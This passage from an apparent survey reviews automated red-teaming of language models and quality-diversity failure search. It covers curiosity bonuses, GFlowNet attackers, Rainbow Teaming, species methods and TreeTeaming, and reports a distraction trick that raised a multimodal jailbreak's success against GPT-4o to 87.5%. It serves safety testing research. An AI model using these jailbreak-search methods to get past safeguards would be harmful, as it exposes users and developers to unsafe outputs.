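$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The second term penalises the attacker for straying far from an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which discourages gibberish. The third rewards randomness. The last contains two novelty bonuses, one for prompts whose word sequences differ from those of earlier prompts and one for prompts whose meaning differs, as measured with embeddings. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

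The experiments used GPT-2, a very small model, as the attacker, and each was run three times. When the target had to continue a text, the bonus produced more varied prompts with about the same success. When the target had to follow instructions, the bonus improved both variety and success. Simply making the attacker's choices more random increased variety much less than the bonus did.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew answers from Llama 2-chat 7B that a classifier rated as toxic. The paper prints four examples, all harmless questions with odd, dismissive answers. In one, the model tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model, and the classifier rates this 94% likely to be toxic. At least some of the 196 are therefore probably classifier errors. An attacker seeking new ways to score highly will tend to find such errors.

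The bonus weights need tuning, because a large bonus can outweigh the reward for success. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later red-teaming paper, reports that bonuses for prompts with new meanings work less well as training continues. One possible reason is that Hong and colleagues' bonus adds up the similarity to every earlier prompt. Suppose the attacker has written 999 prompts of one kind and one of a second kind, with a similarity of 1 between prompts of the same kind and 0.2 between kinds. Another prompt of the second kind has an average similarity of 0.2008 to the history, while a prompt of a new kind has 0.2, so the two earn almost the same bonus. Novelty search avoids this by comparing a candidate only with its nearest neighbours.

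Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, start with a varied set of goals, each with an instruction and criteria for success. The instruction and an example attack tell the attacker what to attempt, and the criteria become a rule-based reward for that goal. The attacker also earns reward when an attack differs from its past attempts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated red-teaming often repeats known strategies or produces new attacks that don't work, and presents this method as an answer to both problems.

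An attack generator that is given its goals can't replace a hard goal with an easier one, as a search that only has to satisfy a broad category can. But its attacks can cover only the goals it is given.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed the aim of training instead of adding a bonus. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

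$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x')$$

Here $Z$ is the total reward of all possible prompts. Suppose only three attacks exist, with invented rewards that add up to 2:

| Attack | Reward | Share of prompts when maximising reward | Share when sampling in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 45% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 0.3 | 0% | 15% |

A developer who asks the first attacker for 100 prompts gets A 100 times and never learns about B, which works nearly as well. The second attacker writes all three prompts, but its average reward is lower (0.77 instead of 0.9).

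Sampling in proportion to reward spreads the attacker's samples over individual prompts rather than over kinds of attack. If A had ten rewordings that each earned 0.9, together they would take up 89% of the samples, and B's share would fall to 8%.

Training minimises the following loss, where $Z_\theta$ is the model's running estimate of $Z$:

$$L(x) = \left( \log Z_\theta + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x) \right)^2$$

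If the attacker has almost collapsed and writes A 98% of the time and B only 1%, then with $Z_\theta = 2$ the loss is about 0.6 for A and 13.6 for B. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of B whenever the attacker writes it. If the attacker never writes B, it gets no such correction. *DiveR-CT* makes this objection and calls it a chicken-and-egg problem.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied Lee and colleagues' method to newer models. In one experiment, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 79%, but the average similarity between prompts fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. The paper lists high similarity as a weakness that needs more work.

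Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame much of this repetition on $Z_\theta$, which is hard to estimate because the number of possible prompts is enormous. Their method compares pairs of prompts, so $Z$ cancels out:

$$L(x_1, x_2) = \left( \log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)} \right)^2$$

In the example, the attacker should write A $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ times as often as B. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as the original one.

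Because the judge's scores are noisy, the method skips pairs whose log rewards differ by no more than 0.5. It would skip A and B, whose log rewards differ by only 0.12, but it would still compare each of them with C, and those two comparisons fix the shares of all three. Without C, the method would not prevent the attacker from dropping B. The method also gives no reward to prompts that contain too many improbable tokens, because the judge sometimes gives gibberish a moderate score.

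With the original loss, the attacker found 14 distinct attacks when a penalty kept it close to a reference model, and 67 when this last filter replaced the penalty. The pairwise loss raised the number to 108, and skipping close pairs raised it to 121. Replacing $Z_\theta$ with a simple average over each batch did about as well as the pairwise loss alone.

### Comparison with Rainbow Teaming

Kwon and colleagues ran several methods against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and collected 1,024 prompts from each. A prompt succeeded if Llama Guard 3 gave the target's answers an average score above 0.5. They grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted each group as one distinct attack. The table gives averages over three trials. Kwon and colleagues did not retrain Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that its developers had already trained on other models.

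| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The curiosity bonus hardly helped here, perhaps because its weights did not suit these models.

Rainbow Teaming's 66.1% is doubtful because an appendix lists only 38 successes among its 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and the main text also describes its success rate as low. If the appendix is right, 33 of Rainbow Teaming's 38 successes were distinct, compared with 107 of Stable-GFlowNet's 976. Stable-GFlowNet would then lead because it succeeds far more often, although a larger share of its successes are repeats. Samvelyan and colleagues reported much higher success rates for Rainbow Teaming on other models, so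 the version tested here may also have been weak.

Rainbow Teaming scored better on other measures of variety. Its prompts were further apart on average (0.79 against 0.48 for Stable-GFlowNet) and shared fewer word sequences. When Kwon and colleagues tried the same prompts on Gemma 3 4B, Rainbow Teaming had almost as many distinct attacks as Stable-GFlowNet (31 against 35).

### Testing one method's defence with another's attacks

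The ranking therefore depends on how a tester measures variety. Kwon and colleagues also ran a cross-attack test, which avoids much of this problem. They trained a copy of the target to refuse one method's attacks, then tried every method's attacks on it. The table shows the success rates.

| Attacks from | Defended against GFlowNet | Defended against Jailbreak-R1 | Defended against Rainbow Teaming | Defended against Stable-GFlowNet |
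|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GFlowNet | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts gave little protection against Stable-GFlowNet, whose success rate fell only from 92.6% to 83.2%. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts blocked nearly all attacks. The low success rates of Rainbow Teaming's own attacks are weaker evidence of protection, since those attacks may have rarely worked on the undefended model.

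Grid coverage favors a method that searches along the grid's axes, and the number of distinct attacks depends on the chosen similarity threshold. Neither problem affects the success rates in this test, and a method can't improve its result by splitting its categories more finely. If the categories in Rainbow Teaming's grid had captured most of the target's weaknesses, and its prompts had represented them well, training on those prompts should have blocked most other attacks too, however those attacks were categorized.

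The number of distinct attacks a method found also poorly predicted how well training on them protected a model. Training on the original GFlowNet's 18 attacks cut Stable-GFlowNet's success rate to 22.5%, while training on Jailbreak-R1's 75 cut it only to 56.3%. The two GFlowNet methods probably find similar attacks, because they share an attacker model, its initial training data and a judge. A defence can therefore look strong merely because it is tested against an attacker similar to the one it was trained on.

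The amount of training data may also have mattered. Kwon and colleagues repeated prompts from methods with few successes until each training set had about 900. If Rainbow Teaming really had only 38 successful prompts, each would have appeared about 24 times, so its weak defence could reflect a shortage of examples rather than a narrow search. Training every defence on the same number of different successful prompts would separate the two explanations.

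The paper also doesn't describe retraining the attackers against the defended models, so Stable-GFlowNet's 0.8% success rate against its own defence may mean only that its old attacks stopped working. A new search might still find attacks that work, as one did after Samvelyan and colleagues repaired their model.

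## How the choice of descriptors limits what is found

Rainbow Teaming's archive may have given so little protection against Stable-GFlowNet's attacks partly because it held too few working prompts. But even a grid full of working prompts can miss whole kinds of failure, because of the rule for which prompts the archive keeps.

### How a known failure hides an unknown one

The argument has three steps.

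1. An archive protects a difference between two failures only if one of its axes records that difference. Failures that differ in any other way can land in the same cell.
2. Each cell keeps only its fittest solution.
3. A new kind of failure that lands in the same cell as a known, higher-scoring one therefore disappears. The algorithm either rejects it on arrival or replaces it when the known kind turns up.

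Suppose a grid has 100 cells. A known kind of failure scores 0.9 in every cell, and a second kind, which no axis distinguishes from the first, scores 0.7 in every cell. MAP-Elites will end up with the known kind in all 100 cells. The table compares this archive with one that holds the second kind in half the cells.

| Archive | Coverage of failures | QD-score | Kinds of failure stored |
|---|---|---|---|
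| Known kind in all 100 cells | 100% | 90 | 1 |
| Each kind in 50 cells | 100% | 80 | 2 |

The usual measures can't reveal the loss, and the QD-score is higher for the less informative archive. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) similarly argue that these measures do not show whether an archive has the right kind of diversity for the task. They suggest testing the finished archive in situations that were not part of the search. For robots that had learned to cross a maze, they closed off paths to make 16 versions with one route each, then checked whether the archive had a robot for every route.

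The example assumes that the known failure can occur in every cell, which is often untrue. In the joystick study, the failure with one bottle behind the other survived in cells where the user was nearly perfect, so the expected failures from noisy input could not occur. Axes that confine the known failures to one part of the grid therefore let the search keep unknown failures elsewhere, even if nobody thought of an axis for them.

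The scoring rule also affects which failures are kept. DeepHyperion's follow-up capped its scores. With a cap of 0.6 in the example, both kinds of failure would score 0.6, and each cell would keep whichever reached it first. If the second kind made up a tenth of the failures generated, it would hold about 10 of the 100 cells. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so it would store both kinds in each cell.

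### When a log of every trial helps

One reply is that the archive is only a summary. The search may still try failures of the second kind, and the tester can log every trial. This works if the search produces such failures often enough and the tester can recognise them among the others.

The algorithm creates new candidates by mutating elites, so a discarded failure has no descendants. If 1 in 100 mutants of a known failure shows the second kind of failure, a run of 10,000 trials will still log about 100 examples. But suppose the second kind requires two changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance, and a candidate with only one of them scores below the elite in its cell. The algorithm discards that candidate, so a single mutation has to make both changes, and the log will contain about one example.

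In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between what a search tries and what it keeps, though for robot behaviours rather than failures. In one task, the search looked for ways to place a robot arm's hand at as many points as possible, and in the other, for robots that reached as many places in a maze as possible. The true descriptor was the final position, but most versions of the search had to learn their own descriptors. The table gives the coverage of true positions, both for every solution tried and for only those in the final archive.

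| Descriptors | Arm, all tried | Arm, kept | Maze, all tried | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the data alone | 59.0% | 19.0% | 45.3% | 21.0% |
| Learned from similarity judgements | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

When the arm search used descriptors learned from the data alone, it tried three times as many positions as it kept. Logging every position it tried would have closed about two thirds of the gap between its archive and the archive from a search that used the true positions. In the maze, a log would have closed about three quarters of the gap. The rest would have remained because the search with learned descriptors reached fewer places.

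The log was easy to read here because the researchers knew how to sort it. A tester looking for an unlisted kind of failure would not know how, and would have to read a large sample of the log or group failures by something other than the archive's axes, as Kang and colleagues did when they grouped a walker's failed runs by similarity. A log is most useful when someone later suspects a particular kind of failure and can search for it.

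### The cost of more axes

Adding an axis that separates the two kinds would fix this, but the number of cells is the product of the number of values on each axis, so it grows quickly as axes are added. The last column assumes 50,000 trials, which is within the range Rainbow Teaming used in one run.

| Axes with ten values each | Cells | Trials per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 |
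| 4 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

With five trials per cell, a weak failure can stay in its cell because the search finds nothing better to replace it. Vassiliades and colleagues describe this as a loss of selection pressure, and report that grids had been used only with two to six axes. Each yes-or-no feature added to a grid doubles the number of cells, so a tester who isn't sure which of ten such features matters, and adds all ten to a grid of 100 cells, gets 102,400 cells.

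CVT-MAP-Elites fixes the number of cells in advance. It spreads that many points evenly through the descriptor space and assigns each solution to the nearest point. This keeps the archive small, but each cell has to cover a wider range of each descriptor as more descriptors are added. If 1,000 cells were equal cubes that filled a space with two descriptors, each would span about 3% of each descriptor's range. With ten descriptors, each would span about half the range, so two failures that differ clearly in one descriptor could easily share a cell.

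Some of those regions may also be impossible to reach. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses the output of an image-recognition model as its descriptor, which gives 2,560 numbers per solution. Nobody can easily predict how much of such a space a system will cover. Too many regions weaken selection and lower quality, while too few reduce diversity. The method therefore fixes only the maximum number of regions and moves them as the search finds new solutions.

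### Where the axes come from

The searches in the earlier cases got their descriptors from quite different sources. Enhanced POET has no grid, but its novelty measure serves the same purpose.

| Source of the descriptors | Example | What it separates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features picked by hand | Joystick scenarios | Distances between bottles, amounts of noise in the user's input | Whether the bottles stand side by side or one behind the other |
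| A list of harms and styles | Rainbow Teaming | Risk categories and attack styles | Different weaknesses behind two prompts with the same labels |
| Scales scored by a model | Munshi and colleagues' map | How indirect a request is, how much authority it claims | Which kind of harm the answer contains |
| Rankings of agents | Enhanced POET | Courses that put the agents in a different order | Different reasons why every agent fails |
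| Activations of the tested model | Q-DEG | Scenes that the model processes differently at the first step | Different mistakes later in the attempt |

The first three depend on someone choosing the features. That choice can matter a great deal, as it did when Mazouni and colleagues ran novelty search on the same walker with four different pairs of descriptors. Rankings and activations do not need a list of features, but they can still miss differences.

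Rainbow Teaming's filter on wording doesn't solve the problem either, because a prompt that passes it is kept only if it beats the one already in its cell.

### Descriptors learned from sensor data

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, argue that a descriptor can mask differences between robot behaviours. If the descriptor is the final position of an object that a robot pushes, the search looks for ways to move the object to different places, but not for different paths to the same place. Their algorithm, AURORA, learns its descriptors rather than relying on ones chosen by hand.

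1. The search runs as usual, except that each trial returns raw sensor data, such as a camera image. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the original, turns this data into a descriptor. The default is ten numbers.
2. The autoencoder trains on the sensor data of all the stored solutions, and AURORA recalculates their descriptors.

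AURORA has no grid. It adds a solution if its descriptor is further than a threshold $d_{\min}$ from that of every stored one. A solution that falls within the threshold has to compete with its nearest neighbour, so masking can still occur over short distances. The threshold adjusts to keep the number of stored solutions $|C|$ near a target $N$:

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min} \left( 1 + K (|C| - N) \right)$$

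If $K$ is 0.0001, the target is 10,000 and the archive holds 10,500 solutions, the threshold rises by 5%. New solutions must then differ more from those already in the archive to be added, and AURORA regularly re-adds the old ones under the new threshold.

Grillotti and Cully ran 20 trials on each of three simulated tasks, comparing AURORA with a search that used a hand-picked descriptor, the final position. AURORA covered nearly as many final positions, although final position was not specified as its descriptor. It also found variation that the hand-picked descriptor did not measure. A six-legged robot ended up in a wider range of orientations, and in some runs it learned to roll onto its back. In an air hockey task, the puck took more varied paths to the same place. AURORA's air hockey solutions had lower fitness and used more energy than those found with the hand-picked descriptor.

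AURORA found fewer orientations with only two learned features than with more, because the autoencoder had to drop some of the information in the images.

Replacing the designer's list of descriptors with an autoencoder assumes that the important differences appear in the sensor data and are large enough for the autoencoder to preserve. Someone still has to choose the sensor and when to record its data. For the walking robot, the data was a single overhead picture at the end of each trial, so two gaits that finished in the same pose would look identical even if one had nearly tipped the robot over.

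Learned descriptors also separate solutions in ways that don't matter. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) points out that a limited archive can fill up with irrelevant behaviours. Its extension, RUDA, regularly uses the archive to solve a task and records which solutions were useful. RUDA then multiplies a new solution's distances to the stored ones by the new solution's relevance, which is 1 divided by its average distance to the nearest useful solutions.

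Suppose two candidates are each 0.3 from their nearest stored neighbour, and the threshold for counting as new is 0.2. One lies 0.5 from the useful solutions, so its relevance is 2, and multiplying its distance by its relevance gives 0.6. The other lies 4 away, so its relevance is 0.25 and the result is 0.075. Only the first counts as new. In tests on a simulated six-legged robot, this weighting produced collections that were both varied and well suited to the task. A failure search could treat known failures as the useful solutions, but it would then reserve more of the archive for similar failures, and an unfamiliar kind might again be left out.

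In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) tested more directly whether variety by one measure carries over to others. They searched for patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, using five sets of eight descriptors. People had defined three of the sets, and neural networks had learned the other two from a database of patterns. Each search ran 5,000 experiments and was repeated ten times. The searches found great variety by the descriptors they used but little by the others, whether the descriptors were learned or defined by people.

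This is strong evidence that learning the descriptors does not remove the bias, at least for patterns of this kind. Etcheverry and colleagues conclude that no single description captures all the interesting variety. Their method, HOLMES, starts with one learned description and splits it into two when the description stops improving, so different groups of patterns get their own descriptors. A user can then score the groups to direct the search, and in tests with simulated users, very little feedback was enough.

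### Asking people what is similar

Ding and colleagues' method, QDHF, learns descriptors from judgements of similarity. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The method then adjusts its descriptors so that similar solutions lie closer together. If the person picks the second, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\ m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3))$$

Here $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the descriptors of the three solutions, $D$ is the distance between two descriptors and $m$ is a safety margin. If the second solution is 0.6 from the first, the third is 0.4 from the first and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.3. Training pulls the second solution closer to the first and pushes the third away until the loss is zero.

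The method keeps collecting judgements during the search because random early solutions give little information about the better ones that come later. On the robot arm, the full method kept 59.9% of positions, while a version that collected all its judgements at the start kept 34.1%.

However, no people took part in QDHF's two robot tasks. A program answered each question by comparing true positions, so its answers already reflected the right descriptors. The results show that the method can recover descriptors from comparisons, but not that people would supply the right ones. In a third task, generating images from a text description, the judgements came from a model trained on human ratings. In a blind study, 50 people judged QDHF's images more varied in about 67% of answers and the standard method's in 25%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that descriptors its own method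 learned from feedback matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone.

The method assumes that people can see the differences that matter. This is reasonable for images, but two jailbreaks may look alike and exploit different weaknesses, and a person who sees only the text would group them together. People are also asked to compare only solutions from the archive, so if a known failure has already replaced a different kind there, nobody will be asked to compare the two.

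### Grouping prompts into species

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell replace the grid with species, which are groups of prompts with similar text. The search starts from 50 prompts in public datasets. A language model rewrites and combines them, mostly within a species. A prompt's fitness is the score that OpenAI's moderation model gives the response for one type of harm.

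They compared two ways of measuring how different two prompts are. The first compares their embeddings, using the angle between them. The second uses a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another, and averages both directions:

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \left[ P(p \text{ implies } q) + P(q \text{ implies } p) \right]$$

A request for a rye bread recipe implies a request for a bread recipe, but not the other way round. If the probabilities of these two implications are 0.9 and 0.1, the difference between the requests is 0.5.

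There were also two ways to form species. In the first, a prompt joins if it is close enough to the species' leader, its fittest member. In the second, it joins if it is close enough to a well-connected member, so a chain of similar prompts can link two prompts that have little in common.

On a test set of 3,139 prompts, embeddings with chains gave 167 species, and 1.7% of their members were off topic. Implication with chains gave 10 species, one of which held 96% of all the grouped prompts, and 80.6% of members were off topic. Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times with 2,000 prompts per run, and the table gives the medians.

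| Method | Species at the end | Average fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | none | 0.60 |

The differences between leaders and chains could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for both measures included zero. The top prompts became less varied during the search in every version, and versions with more species were not reliably more varied. A search with two species scored as well as one with 55, but its best prompts came from fewer topics, and many were variants of the same starting prompt.

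This approach assumes that differences in text correspond to differences in failure. Shelar and Desell warn that differently worded prompts may do the same thing, and that similarly worded prompts may ask for opposite things. The 50 starting prompts and the single type of harm also limit what the search can find, much as a designer's list would.

Species protect weaker failures better than cells do, but not completely. The version with leaders keeps the 25 fittest members of each species and moves the rest to a separate archive, where they are logged but never become parents. In the example of the two hidden kinds, failures that score 0.7 would end up in that archive once their species had 25 members that score 0.9. The version with chains never removes a prompt, but it stops breeding from species that have not improved for a while.

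### Strategies invented during the search

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a language model to extend the list of categories as the search runs. The method searches for combinations of images and text that make vision-language models respond unsafely. It builds a tree in which each branch is a general type of attack and each leaf is a specific strategy. The language model starts with one example and writes three to six strategies, and the system tests each one on 50 harmful questions.

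In each later round, the system either refines an existing strategy or asks for a new one. It refines the most successful strategy that has not used up its two refinements, provided that its success rate is above a threshold:

$$\tau = \max \left( 0.4 \left( 1 - \frac{n}{15} \right),\ 0.1 \right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of strategies so far, and the search stops at 15 strategies. The threshold is about 27% with five strategies and about 13% with ten. If no strategy qualifies, the language model reads the whole tree and proposes a different strategy, either in an existing branch or in a new one. Another model checks that each test uses the intended strategy.

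A weak strategy keeps its own leaf, so a stronger one can't remove it from the record. In the earlier example, both kinds of failure would stay in the record if the language model proposed them as separate strategies. But a strategy that succeeds less than 10% of the time never gets refined, even if a small change would have made it work.

Li and colleagues tested whether the tree mattered by replacing it with a plain list of strategies. The table shows the attack success rate and a measure of how spread out the strategies were.

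| Target model | Tree, success | List, success | Tree, diversity | List, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 94.8% | 2.719 | 2.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 87.8% | 2.731 | 2.608 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.8% | 2.705 | 2.538 |

The tree did better on all three models, though the gain in success was large only on GPT-4o. The strategies were also slightly more spread out than those of 15 published attack methods combined, by 7.2% on one of two measures with 15 strategies. Both measures compare embeddings of the strategies' descriptions, so strategies that score as different may still expose the same weaknesses.

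Another result is better evidence that the search found something new. Li and colleagues noticed that several successful strategies distracted the model before it reached the harmful request. They added a distraction to the published attack FigStep, and its success rate against GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%. The same change raised the success rate of a second published attack from about 5% to 86%. The original attacks evidently didn't use this weakness, although the experiment doesn't show that it was unknown.

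Here the search relies on a language model, instead of a designer's list, to come up with possible attacks and judge which ones are really different. The model may come up with many more than a designer would write down, but it can also give two names to one trick or overlook a weakness that its training data never described. Other parts of the search stay fixed. The 500 questions come from ten harm categories in an existing benchmark, and every image has to be made with a set of 11 tools, such as rotating, blurring or generating a picture. A failure that depends on a different kind of request, or on something these tools can't produce, will never enter the tree.

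## Whether searching for diversity finds more kinds of failure

People who claim that quality-diversity search works better than worst-case search may mean that it finds more failures, more kinds of failure or worse failures. For example, one search of the delivery robot's rooms might find 200 collisions with the same glass door, another might find 40 collisions of five kinds, and a third might find a single crash at twice the speed of any other. Each search would be best by a different measure, so evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others.

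### The comparisons so far

The table lists the main comparisons between a diversity search and a rival.

| Search | Rival | Budget for each method | Outcome | Who defined the diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites on the joystick task | CMA-ES | 10,000 scenarios | More cells filled, but less delay per filled cell | The searchers (their own grid) |
| DeepHyperion on roads | DeepJanus, which also rewards diversity | 10 hours | More failing cells, but a tie on two of three maps in a fairer count | The searchers (their own grid) |
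| CaDRE in traffic | CMA-ES and reinforcement learning | Equal numbers of samples | About twice the best rival's coverage | The searchers (their own grid) |
| Q-DEG on robot scenes | CMA-ES | 3,200 rollouts | About as many failures on two of three models, more varied scenes on all three | Developers of a separate image-recognition network |
| MAP-Elites on control policies | Random testing and MDPFuzz | 5,000 tests | More failures than random testing on all three tasks, more failing cells on one | The searchers (their own grid, plus final states) |
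| Munshi and colleagues' map | PAIR, TAP and GCG | 15,000 queries | More failing cells on two models, none by any method on the third | The searchers (their own grid) |
| Rainbow Teaming on JailbreakBench | PAIR | Unequal, and search effort unknown | More harmful behaviours covered | The benchmark's developers |
| Rainbow Teaming in Kwon and colleagues' test | Reinforcement learning that rewards only success | 1,024 finished prompts | Lower success rate, more distinct attacks | Kwon and colleagues, who were testing their own method |

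POET and the cheese mazes are missing because those studies compared ways of training agents, not ways of finding failures. MADRID is missing because its study compared it only with random positions.

The evidence on whether diversity search finds more failures is mixed. Diversity search usually beats random testing, but CMA-ES, which optimized only for failure, performed about as well as Q-DEG on two of the three robot models.

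Most of these studies could not have shown that diversity search finds worse failures, because their scores have a maximum. The joystick simulation stops after 10 seconds, CaDRE gives every crash with the tested car a score of 1, and Q-DEG's fitness can't exceed 0.75. Once a worst-case search reaches the maximum, no other method can score higher.

Some published comparisons are weaker than they look. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached and explores onward from them, to red-teaming AI agents. The study compares it with manual red-teaming, random inputs and static analysis, but uses typical values from the security literature for those three methods instead of running them on the same agent.

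### Coverage on the searcher's own grid

In five of the eight comparisons, the researchers measured diversity on the same grid that their own method was designed to fill, which is circular. Suppose MAP-Elites and a rival method each find six collisions. The MAP-Elites collisions fall in six different cells of the grid of obstacles and distances, but the robot hits the same glass door every time. The rival's collisions fall in only two cells, but the robot hits a door, a table, a shelf and a staircase. MAP-Elites wins by six cells to two on its own grid, but loses by four objects to one when the collisions are sorted by what the robot hit.

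*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of its six threat categories the attacks trigger. Because the search is also required to reach a minimum number of those categories, a high score partly reflects that requirement. The study also measures how far each attack is from known attacks, which does not depend on the six categories.

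Counting the cells filled in the searcher's grid is reasonable when the tester cares about the grid's features for their own sake. For example, a company that has to test ten risk categories needs to know whether the search found a failure in each one. The count is also a fair way to compare two methods that both try to fill the same grid. It is misleading as evidence that one method finds more kinds of failure than another that never tried to fill the grid.

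### Measures that don't depend on the grid

On Lunar Lander, the quality-diversity methods in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* did better than random testing on the grid, but the final states of their crashes were less varied. The paper concludes that final states alone are not enough to cover diverse faults. That may be right, but which measure is better depends on what developers want to fix. Developers need varied touchdowns to improve the approach to the ground and varied crashes to improve the glide to the landing pad.

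In the Q-DEG study, the diversity search found more visually varied scenes for all three robot models, as measured by an image-recognition network that the search did not use. This measure compares only how the scenes looked, so it doesn't show whether the robots failed in more ways.

**Failures found by another method.** If one method finds most of the failures that another finds, training on the first method's failures should also fix the second's. In Kwon and colleagues' cross-attack test on language models, training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts gave little protection against Kwon and colleagues' own attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on robots. They trained one copy of each model on Q-DEG's scenes and another on CMA-ES's scenes, then tested each copy on held-out scenes from the other method. The table shows the change in success rate from the original model, in percentage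 points.

| Model | Q-DEG training, tested on CMA-ES scenes | CMA-ES training, tested on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | +2 | −18 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +30 | +8 |
| π0.5 | +3 | +32 |

The first column is higher for two models, though for π0-FAST this is mainly because CMA-ES training did harm. It would be higher in every row if Q-DEG had found everything CMA-ES found and more, but for π0.5 it is lower. Training π0.5 on the supposedly narrow CMA-ES set repaired many of the failures in the Q-DEG set, while training it on the Q-DEG set hardly helped with the CMA-ES failures.

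The reversal may come partly from different starting points. The untrained π0.5 succeeded on only 38% of attempts in Q-DEG's scenes and 55% in CMA-ES's, so it had more room to improve on Q-DEG's. The model also tried each scene only four times. Still, the result is reason to doubt that more varied scenes always lead to a broader repair.

People identified the errors in MADRID's football levels and in the joystick scenarios, but each time they sorted the results of only one method. A fair comparison would mix equal numbers of failures from each method and ask people to sort them without knowing which method found which. Kang and colleagues came closer to this by automatically grouping failed walker runs, and in that comparison quality-diversity search did no better than random testing.

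JailbreakBench's list of behaviours also gives a count that doesn't depend on Rainbow Teaming's grid, but the unequal budgets make Rainbow Teaming's lead over PAIR hard to interpret.

### How diversity can lead to worse failures

A search that follows the failure score can miss the worst failure. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time because the score leads it away from the goal. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

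Failure searches can be deceptive too. Suppose the delivery robot bumps into things more often as a room gets more cluttered, but clutter also makes it drive slowly. A worst-case search keeps adding clutter and settles on a room with many gentle bumps. The worst crash happens in a nearly empty room, where the robot picks up speed and hits a single obstacle behind a corner. An empty room causes no collisions, so the worst-case search discards it. MAP-Elites with the number of obstacles as a descriptor would keep the empty room, and a later mutation could add the obstacle.

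Novelty search reached the goal of Lehman and Stanley's hard maze in nearly every run, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal almost never did. In an easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the goal-directed search about 56,000. In both mazes, robots in the goal-directed search clustered in dead ends.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) proves a similar advantage for MAP-Elites over an algorithm that stores the same number of solutions but has no cells, so each new solution competes with the worst one stored. All other settings are the same, so any difference comes from the cells.

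One of their problems is to choose at most $k$ items out of $n$ to get the highest score, where each item adds less as the set grows. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, so MAP-Elites keeps the best set it has found of each size. From any of these sets, adding the right item closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After $k$ additions, the gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

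of the best possible score. For three items this is 8/27, or about 30%. A random mutation adds the right item often enough for the expected number of trials to grow only polynomially with $n$. On some versions of the problem, the algorithm without cells needs an exponential number of trials to reach even about half of the best score.

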